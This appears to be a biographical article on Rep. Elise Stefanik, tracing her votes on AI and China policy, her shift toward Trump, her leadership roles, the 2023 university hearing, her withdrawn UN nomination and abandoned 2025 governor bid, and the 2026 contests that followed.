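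Rep. Josh Gottheimer gave AI more prominence. His office's *At Intelligence Committee Hearing to Review 9/11 Commission Findings* (2026) put his warning about "AI-driven threats" in its headline, and he told the July hearing that a single adversary could now produce fake voices and videos and millions of fake messages. Stefanik helped lead a review that treated AI as a serious risk, but nothing in her statements suggests that recommendation 11 was her idea.

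Her most consequential vote on AI in these years was for Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. That would have affected New York, whose legislature passed a safety bill for large AI developers in June. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1, and in July she voted for the final version without it.

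The May vote is weak evidence of Stefanik's views on state AI laws. The bill contained most of Trump's domestic programme, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who also voted for it, later said she had not known the ban was in it. Still, Stefanik was willing to pass the bill with the ban included, and it would have failed if one Republican had switched sides.

Her recent technology bills again concern competition with China. In March 2026 she and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill to bar "CCP-sponsored companies" from American defence contracts, according to Capitol Releases' *Elise M. Stefanik*, an archive of her press releases. Two weeks later they introduced a bipartisan robotics bill, which her office promoted as a way to secure "America's Robotics Superiority".

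## How did she rise in her party, and why is she leaving Congress?

In January 2017 Stefanik became co-chair of the Tuesday Group, a caucus of moderate House Republicans. Her record in Trump's first years as president was mostly moderate. She opposed his order barring travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries and called his decision to leave the Paris climate agreement "misguided". That December she voted against his tax law because it limited the deduction for state and local taxes that many New Yorkers claim. In March 2019 she was one of 14 House Republicans who tried to override his veto and end the national emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall. Two months later she was one of eight who voted for the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity.

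Still, she usually sided with Trump. She supported him in 2016 and continued to do so after a recording emerged in which he boasted about groping women, though she said his remarks were wrong. In May 2017 she voted to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law. FiveThirtyEight, a data journalism site, calculated that she voted in line with Trump's position 77.7% of the time in his first term.

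### The impeachment hearings and the 2020 election

In September 2019, House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Trump had held back military aid to make Ukraine investigate Joe Biden. The House Intelligence Committee held the first public hearings that November, which put Stefanik, a member, on national television. On November 15 the committee questioned Marie Yovanovitch, whom Trump had removed as ambassador to Ukraine. Nunes, by then the committee's senior Republican, tried to give Stefanik some of his questioning time. Schiff, the chairman, stopped her, and she accused him of "making up the rules as he goes".

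He was applying a rule that the House had adopted two weeks earlier, which reserved the first 45 minutes on each side for him, Nunes and their lawyers. Stefanik got her own turn later in the hearing. The Washington Post and other outlets called the exchange a stunt, but it made her famous. Trump called her a new Republican star, and donors around the country sent money to her and to Tedra Cobb, her Democratic opponent.

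After Trump lost the 2020 election, she helped him dispute the result. She said that underage, dead and otherwise ineligible people had cast more than 140,000 votes in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. That would have been over a quarter of the county's vote, and Georgia's recounts and investigations found nothing close to that number. In December she signed a brief supporting a Texas lawsuit that asked the Supreme Court to reject the results in four states Biden had won. The court dismissed the case.

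On January 6, 2021, Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. Stefanik condemned the violence, but hours later she voted to reject Pennsylvania's electors. The House defeated that objection 282 to 138. A week later she voted against impeaching Trump over the attack. Harvard's Institute of Politics, where she had been student vice president, removed her from its advisory committee because of her false claims about the election. She called the removal a "badge of honor".

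### Why did she change?

Bloomberg Government's *Stefanik May Propel MAGA Stardom Into New York Governor's Race* (2025) describes her career in the usual way, as a change from "bipartisan lawmaker" to "MAGA star" (MAGA stands for Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again"). People who know her disagree about why she changed.

Many of her critics, including former friends, think she began defending Trump out of ambition, and Confessore's profile largely takes this view. The timing fits, because Democrats won the House in 2018 partly by defeating Republican moderates, and after that the Tuesday Group no longer offered her as much of a future as defending Trump did.

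Her district had also moved toward the Republicans. Within its present boundaries, Obama won it by 51% to 49% in 2012 and Trump won it by 56% to 37% in 2016. But that swing came three years before the impeachment hearings, and Stefanik, running as a moderate in 2016, won 65.3% of the vote, more than in any election since. She didn't need to become a Trump loyalist to beat Democrats. A primary would have been a greater danger to a Republican who crossed him, although she has not faced one since 2014.

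Stefanik may also have acted out of conviction. She had shown distrust of the investigations into Trump before the impeachment hearings, questioning Comey about the FBI's secrecy in 2017 and voting to release the Nunes memo in 2018. If she already thought the FBI had treated Trump unfairly, she could sincerely have seen the impeachment as further unfair treatment. Her own explanation, when she won her leadership post in 2021, was that Republican voters look to Trump as their leader.

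Sincere belief explains her conduct at the hearings better than it explains her claims about Fulton County, which were false and easy to check. Her policy votes also changed less than her loyalties. In 2021 she voted against the Equality Act, which she had supported in 2019. But also in 2021 she was one of 30 Republicans who backed legal status for farm workers in the country illegally, and in 2022 she was one of 47 who voted to protect same-sex marriage in federal law. The biggest change was in how she treated Trump, and after 2019 a Republican's career depended heavily on that, so ambition is probably the largest part of the explanation.

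### Replacing Liz Cheney

The chair of the House Republican Conference runs the closed meetings of the party's House members and directs its message, including the talking points members use in interviews. The members elect the chair by secret ballot. The chair ranks third among House Republicans when they are in the minority and fourth when they have the majority, because the Speaker is then a Republican and ranks first. Stefanik held the post in both situations, which is why Bay News 9 (2025) calls her the former third-ranking House Republican and Fortune (2025) the former "No. 4".

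Liz Cheney of Wyoming held the post when she voted to impeach Trump in January 2021. She survived a first attempt to remove her in February, but she kept publicly calling his claims of a stolen election lies. On May 5 Trump and Steve Scalise, the second-ranking House Republican, endorsed Stefanik to replace her. The next day Stefanik went on a podcast hosted by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and said repeatedly that the party had to work with Trump. House Republicans removed Cheney on May 12 and elected Stefanik two days later, by 134 votes to 46.

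Her opponent was Chip Roy, a Texas conservative who thought her record too liberal. Her votes supported his criticism, since she had sided with Trump's position 78% of the time, compared with about 93% for Cheney. House Republicans chose Stefanik over the more conservative Cheney because Cheney kept contradicting Trump about the election.

Stefanik had also built up goodwill of her own. She led candidate recruitment for the National Republican Congressional Committee before the 2018 elections, in which only one new Republican woman won a House seat. Stefanik blamed the party's habit of staying out of primaries, where many women lost, and left the recruitment job to set up Elevate PAC, or E-PAC, a fund to support women in primaries. When Tom Emmer, the committee's incoming chairman, called this a mistake, she replied that she had not been asking for permission.

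E-PAC endorsed 30 women in 2020, and 18 of them won. Stefanik had made much the same case for backing women in the party's "autopsy" after Romney's defeat, but now she had the money to act on it. It was a good year for Republicans, and some of the women would have won without her, but several of the members who voted for a new conference chair in May 2021 had reason to be grateful to her.

Five days after her election as chair, she and the other House Republican leaders voted against creating an independent commission on the Capitol attack, which 35 Republicans supported. When a House committee began investigating instead, she blamed Pelosi, saying without evidence that the Speaker had known of the threat and failed to act. She later sponsored a resolution to "expunge" one of Trump's two impeachments, as if the House had never passed it.

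Her advertising drew the sharpest criticism. In 2021 her campaign ran Facebook advertisements accusing Democrats of planning a "permanent election insurrection" by giving illegal immigrants amnesty and, eventually, the vote. In May 2022 a white supremacist murdered ten Black people in Buffalo, New York. He believed in the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory in which elites bring in immigrants to displace white people. Adam Kinzinger, an Illinois Republican, said that Stefanik's advertisements had pushed the same theory. An adviser to Stefanik called the accusation disgusting. The comparison had some basis, because the advertisements presented immigration as a plot to replace the existing electorate, though they did not mention race.

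None of this hurt her among House Republicans. They re-elected her as chair over Byron Donalds of Florida after the 2022 elections, and she held the post until January 2025.

### The university presidents

The best-known moment of her career came on December 5, 2023, at a hearing on campus antisemitism two months after Hamas's attack on Israel. Stefanik, a member of the House Education and Workforce Committee, asked the presidents of Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Pennsylvania whether "calling for the genocide of Jews" broke their rules on bullying or harassment. She asked for a yes or no answer, but each president said it depended on the context.

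The clip spread within hours, and members of both parties condemned the answers. Liz Magill of Pennsylvania, already under pressure from donors, resigned four days later. Stefanik wrote, "One down. Two to go." Claudine Gay of Harvard resigned on January 2, 2024, after also facing accusations of plagiarism. Sally Kornbluth of MIT kept her job. The committee opened an investigation of all three universities.

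Stefanik's critics objected mainly to what she counted as a call for genocide. Earlier in the hearing she had included chants of "intifada", an Arabic word for an uprising that people use both for mass protest and for the suicide bombings of the early 2000s. She also included "from the river to the sea", a slogan that some protesters understand as a demand for equal rights and many Jews hear as a demand for Israel's destruction. A university president who answered yes would therefore have seemed to promise to punish students for common protest slogans. The presidents' answer was also close to American free-speech law, which usually protects even hateful political speech unless it threatens or harasses particular people or incites imminent violence.

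Her defenders replied that these universities had not been so careful about free speech in other cases. This argument had some merit. FIRE, a free-speech group, had ranked Harvard last and Pennsylvania second to last of 248 American colleges that September. Stefanik had set a trap with her earlier definitions of slogans, but the question that became famous was about calling for genocide, and the presidents answered it poorly. They could have said that such a call was abhorrent and would nearly always break their rules, and then explained the exceptions.

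### The UN nomination

Six days after winning the presidency again, Trump announced on November 11, 2024, that he would nominate Stefanik as ambassador to the United Nations. She gave up the Conference chair, and Lisa McClain of Michigan succeeded her.

At her hearing before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on January 21, 2025, she promised to fight antisemitism at the UN, support Israel and Taiwan, and use American contributions to press for reform. She wanted the United States and its allies to compete with China for senior posts in UN agencies. She praised the World Food Programme and UNICEF, the children's agency, but accused UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees, of letting Hamas infiltrate it. Democrats pressed her hardest on the Palestinians. She would not say whether Palestinians had a right to self-determination, and she agreed with the view that Israel has a "biblical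 right" to the West Bank. The committee approved her nomination 19 to 3 on January 30.

The full Senate never voted on her nomination. Republicans held the House by 218 seats to 213, and her departure would have left them with one fewer vote until New York held a special election on a date set by its Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul. On March 27, Trump withdrew the nomination and said he had asked Stefanik, "one of my biggest Allies", to stay in Congress. Fortune reported that Republicans, led by Speaker Johnson, were also nervous about two special elections in Florida the next week, both of which the party won.

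Republicans had good reason to keep her in the House, because Trump's tax and spending bill would have failed on a tie eight weeks later without her vote. But she had given up an elected leadership post for a job that she did not get.

In April Johnson appointed her chair of House Republican Leadership, a position vacant for more than a decade, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Stefanik returns to House leadership in role reopened for her* (2025). Bay News 9, citing a press release, said the job covered strategy and communications and had its own budget and staff. It looks like a consolation prize, since McClain remained Conference chair and kept its messaging work. Stefanik returned to the Armed Services and Education committees, and WAMC's *Congresswoman Elise Stefanik reappointed to House leadership roles* (2025) reported that she would keep her seniority on the Intelligence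 Committee.

### The race for governor

A week after that appointment, her allies told Bloomberg Government that she was thinking of running for governor of New York. She entered the race on November 7, 2025, with a launch video in which she described the state as "in ashes" because of crime and high living costs (Izaguirre, 2025, *Elise Stefanik, close ally of Trump, announces run for governor*). She had spent months attacking Hochul over Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist whom New York City had just elected mayor. Stefanik called Mamdani a "jihadist" without evidence.

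New Yorkers had not elected a Republican governor since 2002, so Stefanik needed a united party. In December Bruce Blakeman, the Republican executive of Nassau County on Long Island and another Trump ally, joined the race. He bought advertising on Fox News in West Palm Beach, Florida, near Trump's Mar-a-Lago home, according to KSL's *Rep. Elise Stefanik ends New York governor bid, will leave politics*. The advertisements were evidently aimed at Trump, who had already complained about having to choose between two friends.

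On December 19, six weeks after starting her campaign, Stefanik ended it and announced that she would not seek re-election to the House. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), she said that fighting a long primary was "not an effective use of our time." RedState (2025), a conservative site, reproduced the opening of the statement, which also mentions her family.

Stefanik probably left the race mainly because Trump refused to endorse her. Roy (2026) gives this as the reason in *Bruce Blakeman fires back at GOP rival Elise Stefanik*. Her own complaint about a long primary supports this, because Trump's endorsement would almost certainly have ended the primary. She was well ahead of Blakeman in the polls, but well behind Hochul. Trump endorsed Blakeman the day after she withdrew.

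This does not explain why she gave up her House seat, which she could still have defended. She had lost her elected leadership post and was on bad terms with Johnson. That month, during their dispute over the FBI provision in the NDAA, she had told the Wall Street Journal that he would lose if the House voted again on the speakership. Republicans also seemed likely to lose their majority in 2026, as they did. She would have had much less influence in a seventh term than in her fifth, though the family reasons in her statement may have mattered just as much.

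### The fight over her seat and her party

In June 2026 Anthony Constantino, the owner of a sticker company, won the Republican primary to succeed her. He had Trump's support and beat Robert Smullen, a state assemblyman and the party establishment's choice, according to CBS News' *Trump-backed challenger Constantino projected to beat establishment GOP candidate in primary* (2026).

Stefanik won the seat with 62.1% of the vote in 2024, and the district has 80,000 more registered Republicans than Democrats. But a Siena poll in early October put Blake Gendebien, a Democratic dairy farmer, ahead by 46% to 42%. Constantino had spent $16 million of his own money and had fallen out with local Republican and Conservative Party leaders, according to Raw Story's *'Uniquely the worst Republican opponent'* (2026), which drew on New York Times reporting.

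Constantino won by only 51% to 49% (Nir and Singer's *Morning Digest, sponsored by Civitech* (2026)). The Associated Press did not declare him the winner until Friday, November 6 (Associated Press' *Republican Anthony Constantino wins election to U.S. House* (2026)), when Gendebien conceded (WAMC's *Gendebien concedes in NY-21* (2026)). Democrats did well across the country that week, but Constantino's feuds must also have cost him votes. The result makes the Republicans' caution in March 2025 look more sensible, because a special election with a weak candidate could have gone badly even in NY-21.

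Hochul beat Blakeman by about 60% to 40%, and Stefanik immediately blamed him and the state party. She told the New York Post that he had run a "low energy campaign" with too little money and organisation. The next day Blakeman called her a "selfish, do nothing politician" who had not "lift[ed] a finger" for New York Republicans in 2026. He added that she had enjoyed "one moment of glory", presumably the university hearing, in an otherwise unremarkable career.

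Stefanik replied that she had voted for him and had helped Republicans for decades. She added that she had won all seven of her elections, which is correct if the count includes the 2014 primary and excludes the governor's race she abandoned. Blakeman's attack drew "widespread criticism", according to The Jewish Star's *Inna Vernikov rips Bruce Blakeman's 'petty' Elise Stefanik hit* (2026). Stefanik may be right that his campaign was poor, but a better one is unlikely to have closed a 20-point gap in such a strong year for Democrats, and she would very likely have lost too.

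She has not announced what she will do after January. When Trump withdrew her UN nomination, he wrote that he looked forward to her joining his administration one day, according to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site. Democrats will control the Senate by the time she leaves the House, so she would need some of their votes for any job that requires confirmation. Most Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee voted for her in 2025.
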